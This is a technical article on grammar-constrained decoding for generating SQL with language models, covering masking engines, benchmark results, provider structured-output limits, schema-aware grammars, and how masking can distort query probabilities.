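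XGrammar, an engine from 2024, avoids this by sorting the tokens. At any given position in a rule, most tokens are either allowed or not allowed whatever the stack contains, according to *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Just after `name = 'Anna'` in the five-rule grammar, for example, `AND` is always allowed and `FROM` never is. A closing bracket is allowed only if the query sits inside another one, and `))` only if it sits inside at least two. XGrammar stores the answers for tokens like `AND` and `FROM`, and checks tokens like the brackets against the stack during generation. It also settles some of the uncertain tokens early by looking at how the rules refer to one another. For example, no rule lets a comma follow a condition, so XGrammar can reject tokens that begin with a comma here without looking at the stack.

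SynCode uses terminals for the same purpose. Before generation, it builds a table of masks from the automata for names, numbers and other terminals. During generation, its parser finds which sequences of terminals could come next, and the engine combines their masks. After `SUM(total`, the name could continue or the bracket could close, so the combined mask allows both `_eur` and `)`.

llguidance, the engine behind Microsoft's Guidance library, prepares very little and computes most masks while the model is running. It uses an Earley parser, which keeps a list of every rule that might be in progress, how far each has got and where in the text it began. This suits ambiguous grammars, in which the same beginning fits several rules. llguidance also arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared beginnings, so that it can discard all tokens starting with an impossible character at once.

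### What the masks cost

Most speed tests use JSON, the standard text format for exchanging data between programs. A JSON Schema describes the fields that a JSON document may contain and the type of each, and is unrelated to a database schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) timed three engines on real JSON Schemas with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the medians for medium-sized schemas.

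| Engine | Preparing the grammar | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 7.6 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 29.1 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 46.6 ms |

Generation with Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as `FROM` in step 6 of the trace, Guidance inserts the text without running the model. JSON output repeats fixed field names, so Guidance can often skip the model. SQL has fewer forced continuations, so the gain would probably be smaller.

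These results are from early 2025, and Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the same project that develops Guidance. XGrammar-2, the newest engine, has better figures, also reported by its own developers. It combines an Earley parser with stored masks and targets requests whose grammar keeps changing. In one set of tests, it prepared the grammars in about ten milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than a second. Over whole requests, XGrammar-2 added at most 6% to the time the same models needed without constraints.

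In one experiment, Li and colleagues started with a plain version that prepared every mask in advance. Preparation took almost five seconds, and each mask then took 46 microseconds. Postponing each mask until the model reached that point in the grammar cut preparation to 0.6 seconds but raised the average time per mask to 722 microseconds. Reusing masks from other grammars and compressing long repetitions, such as "up to 250 characters", reduced preparation to 5 milliseconds and the average mask to 126 microseconds. That is about a hundredth of the time Llama 3.1 8B needs for a token.

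Reusing parts of grammars matters for a service that queries many databases, because the rules for `SELECT` and `WHERE` stay the same while the table names change. Li and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 requests, each with 500 functions drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar occurred more than once, but 95.6% of the grammar parts did.

In these tests, llguidance was slower than XGrammar-2, and one small model returned empty outputs with it. Geng and colleagues had found Guidance faster than the original XGrammar. Each team's engine did best in that team's own tests, which used different versions and tasks, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which engine is better. The measurements do show that a good engine no longer slows generation noticeably.

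### What the providers offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers attach a JSON Schema to a request, but each supports only part of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a test version in November 2025, and the feature became generally available in February 2026.

If a JSON Schema of this kind has a single text field called `sql`, the provider guarantees only that the field contains text, which could still be an apology or a query with an unclosed bracket. A JSON Schema could instead describe the parts of a query as nested fields, but providers restrict the schemas they accept. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation excludes recursive schemas, which would let a query contain another query to any depth. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide includes a recursive example but limits each schema to 1,000 listed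 values. For a database as large as those in Spider 2.0-Snow, a list of permitted column names could approach or exceed that limit.

Other limits come from the computation needed to compile the grammar. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it stops compiling after 180 seconds. AWS warns that compiling a new schema on Amazon Bedrock can take about 90 seconds. Both services then store the compiled grammar for 24 hours, but a schema that changes with every question would have to be compiled each time.

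OpenAI also accepts custom grammars, which can describe SQL directly. A developer defines a tool (a function that the model can call) and attaches a grammar for the text that the tool receives. OpenAI accepts regular expressions and grammars in the notation of Lark, a Python parsing library, and enforces them with llguidance. OpenAI doesn't support every Lark feature and may reject a grammar that is too complex, so a small grammar for a particular kind of query is more practical than one as large as PostgreSQL's 20,000-line grammar.

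The documented SQL example has two such grammars, one for PostgreSQL and one for Microsoft's SQL Server. The PostgreSQL version allows roughly this:

```
query → SELECT columns FROM table
        WHERE total_amount > number
        AND order_date > date
        ORDER BY order_date DESC
        LIMIT number ;
```

In an example from its official documentation, OpenAI asked GPT-5 for each customer's five most recent orders above 500 since the start of 2025. The model wrote a query that follows the grammar but ends in `LIMIT 5`, so it returns five orders in all. This is in effect a silent error: if one customer placed the five latest large orders, nobody else would appear in the result. A correct query could number each customer's orders by date and keep the first five, but that requires a nested query. The grammar has no rule for nested queries, so the model could not have written a correct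 one. The SQL Server version has the same fault. OpenAI presents both as successes because each uses the right keyword for its database.

The model also needs instructions about what the grammar permits. OpenAI's example includes an instruction to reason at length about the query and make sure that it obeys the grammar, and Anthropic automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt. Without such instructions, the model may assign nearly all its probability to tokens that the mask then removes. OpenAI warns that a model in an unfamiliar situation can produce long or repetitive text that is valid under the grammar but has the wrong meaning.

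### How far the guarantee goes

OpenAI's guide lists cases in which the response may not match the schema, although it says earlier that there is "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". Anthropic's page similarly describes the output as compliant "in most cases" after first describing it as always valid.

The most common exception is the length limit. The mask ensures that the text so far is a valid beginning, but if generation stops early, the output is incomplete. SynCode, by Ugare and colleagues, eliminated 96% of syntax errors in Python and Go, and the rest occurred because the model reached the maximum length before it finished.

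For SQL, a cut-off can be worse than an error, because many beginnings of a query are themselves complete queries. If the limit cuts the revenue query off after its country condition, this remains:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'DE'
```

PostgreSQL runs the incomplete query and returns 280 because the conditions on refunds and dates are missing. Providers report why generation stopped, and a program should check the reason before sending the query to the database. A refusal, where the model declines the request for safety reasons, is easier to notice because the reply may not follow the format.

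Anthropic mentions another exception, in which the output may capitalise a value differently from the schema's list of permitted values. In its example, the output has "Conversation Topic 3" where the list has "Conversation topic 3". A query for `Paid` would find no rows in a database that stores `paid`.

Unsupported schema features also weaken the guarantee. If a schema sets a minimum of 100 for a number, Anthropic's software libraries remove the minimum before sending the schema and mention it in the field's description instead, so it isn't enforced during generation. Some of the library functions then check the finished answer against the original schema.

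Providers' own systems can also fail. In May 2026, a user reported in *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that GPT-5.4 mini had returned malformed JSON even though strict mode was on and the system reported the response as complete. This happened in three or four of 20 runs when the model also had search tools, and in none of 20 runs without them. The faulty outputs all lacked a comma and the name of the second field.

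Another forum post, *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna): garbage tokens*, describes output that always matched the schema but sometimes contained stray text. In about 7% of some 55 runs, the model added Japanese, Hebrew or other unrelated text just before a closing quotation mark. About half of the runs had a milder version, such as an extra space or full stop. The user suspects token misalignment, in which the mask wrongly blocks a token that combines a question mark with the closing quotation mark, so the model has to continue with something improbable. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the sample is small. In SQL, even an extra space would do damage, because `country = 'DE '` finds no German customers and gives no error.

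In a larger test, Geng and colleagues used 9,558 JSON Schemas from real projects to measure how many schemas the engines could handle. They counted the schemas each engine accepted separately from those for which its output was valid. The best engine handled about twice as many as the worst. The commercial engines of OpenAI and Google handled the fewest on nearly every set of schemas, but when they accepted a schema, their output almost always conformed. They reject schemas they can't enforce, which is much better for a developer than accepting a schema and sometimes producing output that violates it. Among the open-source engines, Outlines exceeded the time limit on many schemas, since some common features took it between 40 seconds and ten minutes.

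Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the engines work, because the test generated only one output per schema. An engine that blocked many valid outputs could still pass if the one it produced was valid. Checking that an engine allows exactly the right outputs is difficult because there are infinitely many of them.

### Validating and retrying

A simpler way to get valid output is to let the model write freely, check the finished text with a program, and, if the check fails, send the model the error message and ask it to try again. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) compared this method with constrained decoding on 9,558 real JSON Schemas. Popular constrained decoding engines covered as little as 50% of the schemas. Validating and retrying covered 95%, but typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

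The study gives several reasons for the gap. Some real schemas contain conditions that no context-free grammar can express, others make the number of states explode, and token misalignment causes further failures. A validator avoids all three problems because it checks only the finished text and can be an ordinary program.

If each attempt fails independently with probability $f$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $f^n$. With a failure rate of 10%, three attempts leave one failure in a thousand. The user with the malformed JSON reported a similar result. Removing one setting left a failure rate of about 10%, and adding up to three retries reduced it to less than one in a thousand. But repeated attempts are often not independent. A model that misunderstands a rule of the format may break it every time, unless the error message explains the rule.

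The comparison also favours retrying because models have seen enormous amounts of JSON, as the study acknowledges. Less common query languages are harder. In the KQL experiments by Muzammil and colleagues, GPT-4o made so few syntax errors that a single retry might fix most of them. Qwen2.5-7B, at 64.1% valid with the database described in its prompt, would need three attempts to reach about 95%, even if the attempts were independent, and each attempt requires a full generation. A mask would reach that rate in one pass. Constrained decoding therefore helps most with small models, rare languages and systems that have to answer quickly. For a strong commercial model writing ordinary SQL, the database's own parser is a good validator and saves anyone from having to write a grammar.

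The grammar can block the invented column `amount` only if it lists the columns in the shop's tables. A syntax check after generation and the mask in the trace both let `amount` through.

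## Writing a grammar for the language and the database

A schema-aware grammar allows only the table and column names of one database. A developer writes the general rules once for each query language, and a program adds the names from the database's catalogue, so a new column requires no manual work.

### From the schema to the rules

*Schema-Constrained Grammar-Guided Generation of GQL Queries from Natural Language* (Melo and Pan, 2025) proposes schema-aware grammars for GQL, a query language for graph databases, which store data as nodes and the relationships between them. Most applications need only part of a query language, and the grammar for an application that only answers questions can leave out the commands that create, change or delete data. The remaining rules contain gaps for the names of nodes, relationships and properties, and a program expands each rule once for every matching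 item in the schema. In a sports example, a `PLAYS_FOR` relationship has two properties, a position (text) and the points scored (an integer). After `PLAYS_FOR`, the expanded rules allow only these properties, each with a value of the right type. Melo and Pan did not measure how well this method works.

The same expansion works for the shop. Braces mark what the program fills in:

```
query          → {table}_query
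{table}_query  → SELECT {table}_value FROM {table}
               | SELECT {table}_value FROM {table} WHERE {table}_test
{table}_value  → {table}_number | {table}_text | {table}_date
               | SUM ( {table}_number )
{table}_test   → {table}_check | {table}_test AND {table}_check
{table}_check  → {table}_number compare number
               | {table}_text compare 'text'
               | {table}_date compare 'date'
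{table}_number → {each numeric column of the table}
{table}_text   → {each text column of the table}
{table}_date   → {each date column of the table}
compare        → = | <> | < | >=
```

For `orders`, the expanded rules include these:

```
query         → customers_query | orders_query | order_items_query
orders_query  → SELECT orders_value FROM orders
              | SELECT orders_value FROM orders WHERE orders_test
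orders_number → id | customer_id | total
orders_text   → status
orders_date   → placed_on
```

The other two tables have no date columns, so the program leaves out their date rules.

In the fourth step of the earlier trace, the new grammar's mask removes `amount` and `*`, which leaves only `total`. Only the `orders` table has a `total` column, so the parser then allows only `orders` after `FROM`. The grammar also blocks `SUM(status)` and `total = 'paid'`, because its rules treat numbers and text as separate types.

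The program could also list stored values. A rule that allows only `'DE'` and `'FR'` after `country` would prevent the search for `'Germany'`. But if the manager asked about Spain, where the shop has no customers, the model would have to name a wrong country or drop the condition, and the query would return a plausible figure. Without the rule, the model could write `'ES'`, and the query would correctly return nothing. Listing values is safer when the set is fixed, as with order statuses.

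Joins are harder, because the revenue query reads from two tables and needs rules for the pair. A database with $n$ tables has $2^n - 1$ possible combinations, which is more than a million for 20 tables. A practical grammar includes only the useful joins and can write them out in full:

```
joined_query  → SELECT joined_value
                FROM orders AS o JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
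                WHERE joined_test
joined_number → o.id | o.customer_id | o.total | c.id
joined_text   → o.status | c.name | c.country
joined_date   → o.placed_on
```

With matching rules for `joined_value` and `joined_test`, this rule covers the revenue query and prevents a join on the wrong columns. The model can still leave out the refund condition. The aliases `o` and `c` are part of the rule, so the model can't choose its own.

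### Names that depend on context

Fixed aliases avoid a problem that context-free rules can't solve. In this query, the alias `o` exists only inside the brackets:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
WHERE c.id IN (SELECT o.customer_id FROM orders AS o WHERE o.total > 100)
  AND o.status = 'paid';
```

PostgreSQL rejects the last line, although `status` is a real column and the query follows the grammar of SQL. If the model can invent any alias, a grammar would have to check that the name before each dot matches an alias defined elsewhere in the query, and that the alias stands for a table containing the column named after the dot.

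No context-free grammar can check such repetition in general. The standard example is the language of all strings made of one word written twice, such as `abcabc`. A pushdown automaton can store the first `abc` on its stack, but the stack returns the last letter first, so the automaton can recognise the mirror image `abccba` but not the copy. Melo and Pan give a similar example for graphs, in which a query defines `v2` as a team and then reads `v2.birthplace`, a property that only players have. They suggest checking for this after generation, when a program can check the complete query.

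### Checking names during generation

A program can also check aliases while the model is writing. Compilers do this with a symbol table, a list of the names that are valid at the current point and what each one stands for. The parser adds a name when the text defines it, and when a subquery closes, the parser removes the names defined inside:

| Text just written | Valid aliases |
|---|---|
| `FROM customers AS c` | `c` = `customers` |
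| `(SELECT o.customer_id FROM orders AS o` | `c` = `customers`, `o` = `orders` |
| `WHERE o.total > 100)` | `c` = `customers` |

After the closing bracket, the mask allows `c.` but blocks `o.`, so the model can't write the faulty last line.

SQL complicates this because a query uses its aliases before it defines them. When the model writes `SELECT c.name`, `c` is still undefined, so the program must record that the `FROM` clause has to define `c` as a table with a `name` column. In the shop, only `customers` qualifies. Until the text meets this requirement, the mask must block `WHERE` and the end of the query.

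Synchromesh, a 2022 system by Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, brought constraints of this kind to large commercial models. *On the Effectiveness of Pretrained Models for API Learning* (2022) describes how Synchromesh first retrieves examples for the prompt and then has the model write a program under constraints. The model proposes a token, and Synchromesh computes a mask only if that token breaks a rule, so it doesn't check the whole vocabulary when the token is valid. This approach suited OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, which Synchromesh could access only through an API.

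Another approach lets the model finish a name and then goes back if the name is wrong. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2025) combines this backtracking with a SQL grammar. Generation pauses after each table or column name while a short program looks the name up in the schema. If the name isn't there, the tool deletes it and lets the model try again, up to 20 times per query. To stop the model from repeating itself, the tool multiplies a token's probability by 0.3 each time the token is rejected. For example, if the model gives `amount` a probability of 0.6 and `total` 0.4, greedy decoding first writes `amount`. If `amount` is rejected, its probability falls to 0.18, and the model writes `total` instead.

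On Spider's 1,034 development questions, the average accuracy of nine small models was about 29% without constraints, 35% with SynCode's grammar and 42% with IterGen's backtracking. Two of the models account for much of the gain. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered none of the questions correctly without a grammar and 50.7% with IterGen, so its unconstrained output probably had the wrong format. The most accurate model improved only from 62.6% to 63.7%. Even with backtracking, about a quarter of queries failed to run, because a query needs more than correct names.

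*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) attaches logical conditions to the grammar's rules. In one example, a rule joins a run of the letter a, a run of b and a run of c. Each run carries a count of its letters, and a condition on the rule rejects any text in which the counts differ. No context-free grammar can enforce this requirement. A similar condition for SQL could reject any alias not defined in the same part of the query. SEM-CTRL allows a token only if at least one reading of the text so far still satisfies every condition. The time this check takes grows exponentially in the worst case, and writing the conditions requires knowing a specialised logic language.

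Albinhassan and colleagues' experiments, which didn't involve SQL, show the difference between valid and correct output. In one, Llama 3.1 70B planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks in 50 problems. Without constraints, 40% of its plans were valid and 30% reached the goal. With the constraints, every plan was valid, but only 40% reached the goal. That share rose to 98% when SEM-CTRL also searched through many valid plans and scored each by its distance from the goal. A Text-to-SQL system can't use such a score, because the right answer isn't known in advance.

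### Reusing queries that people have checked

Companies often ask the same question with different values, such as revenue from Germany in March and from France in April. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, use this repetition in a system called TeCoD, which makes templates from expert-approved past queries by replacing their constants with blanks. For a new question, TeCoD looks for a matching template and turns it into a grammar that lets the model fill only the blanks. The aliases and joins come from a query that already works, so there are no scope rules to check.

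In the shop's revenue query, TeCoD would also blank out `'refunded'`, because it treats all constants alike. The model could then fill in `'paid'` and exclude the wrong orders. It would be safer to keep constants that express a company rule.

Jivani and colleagues tested the method on about half of BIRD's development questions, after storing a query with the same structure for each. They compared three ways of using the stored queries: including the three most similar examples in the prompt, instructing the model to follow the matching template, and enforcing the template with a grammar.

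| Model | Similar examples | Template in the prompt | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.65% | 54.55% | 86.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.90% | 84.16% | 89.22% |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-14B | 79.87% | 90.39% | 88.05% |

The smallest model rarely followed the template unless the grammar enforced it. The largest model did slightly better without enforcement, perhaps because it could depart from a template that didn't fit.

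If the matcher picks the wrong template, the query will certainly be wrong. On BIRD, the matcher assigned a template to about 11% of the questions that had no matching template, and accuracy on such questions fell by 3 to 7%. TeCoD therefore helps only where questions recur. In the query log of a large bank, more than half of the queries would have matched an earlier one. Microsoft's KQL logs look less promising because many new templates appear in them each month.

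### When a grammar makes answers worse

Apart from the wrong templates, all these constraints remove only text that would fail anyway, as long as the grammar covers every valid query the model might write. *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling* (Chermsirivatana and MacCormick, August 2026) measured what happens when it doesn't. The paper tested a schema-aware grammar with four Qwen2.5 models, compressed to four bits per parameter, on Spider's 1,034 development questions. It also tested beam search, which keeps several partial queries and continues the most probable ones.

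| Model | No grammar, greedy | Grammar, greedy | Grammar, 2 beams | Grammar, 8 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| 1.5B | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.482 | 0.505 |
| 3B | 0.477 | 0.445 | 0.516 | 0.562 |
| 7B | 0.643 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.654 |

With greedy decoding, the grammar helped the 1.5B model and harmed the two larger ones. All three differences are statistically significant. For the 3B model, the grammar corrected 25 wrong answers but made 58 correct ones wrong. For the 7B model, it corrected 28 and made 73 wrong, a net loss of 45 correct answers, or 4.4 points.

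Chermsirivatana and MacCormick show that masking alone can't explain the loss. The mask divides the probability of every allowed token by the same number, the feasible mass, so the ranking of those tokens doesn't change. If the grammar accepts a query that the model writes greedily without it, the mask allows every token in that query, and each token is still the most probable at its step. The model therefore writes the same query with the mask. The argument doesn't extend to sampling, where the larger probabilities of the remaining tokens can change what the model draws.

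A greedy output can therefore change only if the grammar rejects it. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick confirmed this for the 3B model by parsing the original versions of 400 outputs that had changed, all of which the grammar rejected. Some of these originals were correct answers, and an independent parser accepted all the correct ones as valid SQL.

The grammar was missing some ordinary constructions. It had no rule for `IS NOT NULL` or for outer joins, which keep rows that have no match in the other table. It also rejected many of the aliases that the models chose. After `IN`, it accepted a subquery but not a list of values. Suppose a model wants to write this condition:

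```sql
WHERE country IN ('DE', 'FR')
```

The grammar allows only a subquery after `IN (`, so the mask blocks the quotation mark and forces `SELECT`. The model must then continue with a subquery instead of the string it would otherwise have written, and in the experiment this led to pointless repetition. A larger model writes more correct queries, which such gaps in the grammar can break, and fewer invalid ones, which the grammar can repair.

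Beam search recovered some of the loss, probably because it can continue with another partial query when the mask blocks the best one. With two beams, the 7B model scored slightly above its result without a grammar. But beam search was not tested without a grammar, so the beams may have helped for other reasons. In 11 of 16 comparisons, beam search was also significantly more accurate than drawing the same number of samples and choosing the most common result. It was significantly less accurate in none.

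Extra computation didn't generally make up for a smaller model. The 1.5B model with two beams did beat the 3B model with greedy decoding, by 0.482 to 0.445, but the incomplete grammar had lowered the 3B model's score, which was 0.477 without it. All these results come from one family of small models, one benchmark and a single run per setting.

### Why other studies found gains

In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a SQL grammar helped every model they tested on the same 1,034 questions. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 23.1% to 24.9%, Gemma 3 270M from 0.4% to 1.4%, and Qwen2.5 0.5B from 21.1% to 21.2%, which is about one question. They had first repaired the grammar, which came from SynCode and could not parse `NOT` in conditions. All the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and Chermsirivatana and MacCormick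 also found small gains at that size.

That paper is mainly about speed. Parser stack classification computes in advance which stacks allow each token and combines the results into one automaton. During generation, the automaton reads the stack once and returns the whole mask. For SQL with Llama 3's vocabulary, producing the mask took 2.6 microseconds, compared with 826 for llguidance. But preparing the grammar took 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory, which rules out rebuilding a large grammar whenever a column changes.

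*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) presents distance-guided decoding, a method that addresses the length limit that can cut off a query. It estimates how many more tokens each partial query needs to finish and drops those that would not finish within the limit. It also uses beam search with four beams. On Spider, every query it produced was syntactically valid. Accuracy rose for all three models, whereas SynCode lowered accuracy for the same models.

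| Model | No grammar | SynCode | Distance-guided | Distance-guided, no beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 39.6% | 51.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8% | 43.2% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 23.8% |

Without beam search, the new method did far worse than using no grammar. Collura and colleagues explain that with a single beam, the method has to take a token proposed by the grammar whenever the model's proposals are invalid, and such tokens lead to poor queries. The gains therefore depend on beam search, which the model without a grammar didn't use. That model also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which usually gives lower accuracy than greedy decoding.

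The SynCode figures are less certain. Those for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are identical in every column, including running time, so one set may be a copying error. In the experiments in the IterGen paper, which SynCode's developers co-wrote, SynCode never lowered a model's overall accuracy. But Li and colleagues left SynCode out of their speed tests because it blocked the correct next token too often, which they attributed to a bug. SynCode's algorithm has been proven never to block a valid token, but a faulty implementation still can.

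*Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) reports the same effect of model size in BlendSQL, an extension of SQL whose queries can call a language model. A grammar prevented many syntax errors but did not consistently improve accuracy. Small models tended to benefit, while Llama 3.3 70B did worse. Glenn and colleagues suspect mistakes in the grammar or side effects of inserting text without running the model when the grammar allows only one continuation, but they didn't investigate further.

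Differences in coverage, model size and decoding method thus explain most of the disagreement. A complete grammar with a correct engine should not lower accuracy under greedy decoding, whatever the size of the model, because it would change only queries that the database would have rejected. But some of the changed queries will run and return a wrong answer, where the original would have produced an error message.

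### Testing a grammar before using it

A simple test would have revealed the rejected queries in Chermsirivatana and MacCormick's study. The test uses the grammar to parse queries that are known to be good and counts the rejections. The company's query log is a good source of these queries if someone has checked the answers. Correct queries that the model wrote without a grammar are just as important, because they show which constructions and aliases it tends to use.

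After sorting the rejections by cause, the developer can decide which are intended, such as rejecting a command that deletes data. The others need new grammar rules, starting with the most frequent. If a random sample of $n$ queries produces no unintended rejections, the true rate of unintended rejections is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). For example, 300 queries with no unintended rejections suggest a rate below 1%.

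The test also needs queries that the grammar should reject, since a grammar that accepts everything would otherwise pass. A short list for the shop could start like this:

| Part of a query | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `WHERE c.country IN ('DE', 'FR')` | accept |
| `WHERE o.placed_on IS NOT NULL` | accept |
| `FROM customers AS c LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON …` | accept |
| `WHERE c.name = 'O''Brien'` | accept |
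| `SELECT SUM(o.amount)` | reject |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | reject |

An apostrophe inside SQL text is written twice, as in `'O''Brien'`. In one of TeCoD's failures, the model ended a value with two quotation marks. The grammar parsed them as an apostrophe, so the rest of the query became part of the text.

Spacing and capitalization also affect accuracy. When Jivani and colleagues put two or three spaces between some words of a fixed template, accuracy fell from 92.11% to 79.99% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.20% to 34.88% for CodeS-1B. The extra spaces don't change the query's meaning, so a grammar should accept the model's usual format.

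A parser can accept a query that the masking engine blocks, so the good queries should also go through the engine. Li and colleagues split known queries into the model's tokens and checked at each step whether the mask allowed the next token. They used 1,000 SQL queries that their grammar could already parse, so any rejection indicated a fault in the engine. With Llama 3's vocabulary, llguidance accepted 99.9% of the queries and XGrammar 99.7%, but an engine called Formatron accepted only 67.0% because it rejected column aliases.

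The final check is to run the model with greedy decoding on the same questions, with and without the grammar. Where the two outputs differ, the grammar should reject the one generated without it. If the grammar accepts that output, the engine has a fault. If the grammar rejects it but the database runs it and returns the right answer, the grammar is missing a rule.

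## Keeping the constraint from lowering accuracy

Constraining a model with a grammar can make its answers worse even when the grammar is complete and has none of the gaps that made the larger Qwen models lose correct answers. Masking changes the relative probabilities of valid queries, often favouring ones to which the model assigns low probability. A format that allows only the query also leaves the model no room to reason before it answers.

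### How masking changes the odds

Suppose the shop's grammar fixes the aliases `o` for `orders` and `i` for `order_items`, and the model has written `SELECT SUM(` in answer to the revenue question. It gives token A, `i.`, a probability of 0.6 and token B, `o.`, 0.4 (the numbers here are invented). After `i.` the model would write `total` with probability 0.9 and `price` with 0.1. After `o.` it would write `total` with 0.9 and `amount` with 0.1. The columns `i.total` and `o.amount` don't exist, so if the model gets the rest of the query right, a valid ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9.

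The mask can't block `i.`, because a valid query can begin that way, so 60% of masked samples start with it. The mask then removes `total`, which leaves `price` as the only option. The finished query adds up unit prices without multiplying them by quantities and returns 35 instead of 80.

How far the mask changes the odds depends on the feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step:

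$$\alpha_t = \sum_{v \text{ allowed}} p(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Because masking divides each allowed token's probability by $\alpha_t$, it produces a valid query $y$ with probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\alpha_t} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. The model's own distribution over valid queries is $p(y \mid x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of all valid queries. $Z$ is the same for every query, but the formula divides by the product of the feasible masses, which depends on the path. If the model gave most of its probability to invalid tokens at some steps, the product is small, and dividing by it makes the query more likely.

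| Query contains | Model's probability | Product of feasible masses | With masking | Model's own distribution over valid queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SUM(i.price)` (A) | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 / 0.42 = 14% |
| `SUM(o.total)` (B) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 × 0.9 | 40% | 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% |

Without a mask, the model would write the correct query 36% of the time, the wrong one 6% of the time, and a query that the database rejects 58% of the time. With the mask, it writes the correct query 40% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time, and the wrong queries run without an error message. A system that draws several masked queries and keeps the most common result would usually return the wrong answer, 35.

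Validating and retrying does better here. If each attempt starts afresh, the first valid query has an 86% chance of being correct, because discarding invalid queries doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. This takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is about 2.4 in this example but could be thousands for a long query under a strict grammar.

The formula also shows that masking never makes a valid query less likely, because it divides by feasible masses, none of which is greater than 1. Masking can therefore lower accuracy only if a better method would choose differently among the valid queries, or if the model would have reached the right answer through text that the grammar forbids.

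### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) stated the first of these problems precisely in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. The aim is to sample valid strings in proportion to the model's own probabilities. To do this one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each token's probability by its expected future grammaticality, the chance that the unconstrained model would continue from there to a valid string. In the shop example, these chances are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the correct ratio of 0.06 to 0.36. An ordinary mask in effect uses 1 for every token that could lead to a valid string.

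Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only `00000` and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then allowed only `00000`, even though the model assigned that string an extremely low probability.

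Computing the exact chances would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates them from its own samples. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every valid beginning, as a mask does, and after each sample it lowers the estimates along that path by the probability that the mask removed. If the first sample in the shop example takes path A, the estimate for A falls to 0.1, and the next sample takes A with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or 13%. After one sample of B as well, the split between A and B is exact, at 14 to 86.

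Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. But the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and real queries have far more than two paths. The chances also depend on the prompt, so the estimation starts again with each new question.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes another way to reach the same distribution, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The method starts from a complete valid output and repeatedly rewrites its ending. *TreeCoder* (2025) notes that MCMC can converge quickly on structured tasks, and that both ASAp and MCMC can stop whenever time runs out.

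Common serving software does not correct the distortion. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang often combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that this combination reproduces the distorted masked distribution rather than the model's own distribution over valid strings, even though speculative decoding is designed to leave the large model's distribution unchanged.

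### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several queries side by side and uses the feasible masses to correct their weights. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced this way of steering language models and put its cost close to that of beam search. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied it to Text-to-SQL. Their program repeats three operations:

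1. Extend each partial query by one token, using an ordinary mask.
2. Multiply the query's weight by the feasible mass at that step, and by the result of any further check.
3. If a few queries hold most of the weight, redraw the whole set in proportion to the weights, so that promising queries are copied and poor ones disappear.

With ten partial queries in the shop example, about six would begin with A and four with B. After the next step, each A has a weight of 0.1 and each B a weight of 0.9. The totals are 0.6 and 3.6, again 14% and 86%. This correction needs no extra model calls, because the program already computes the feasible masses for the mask.

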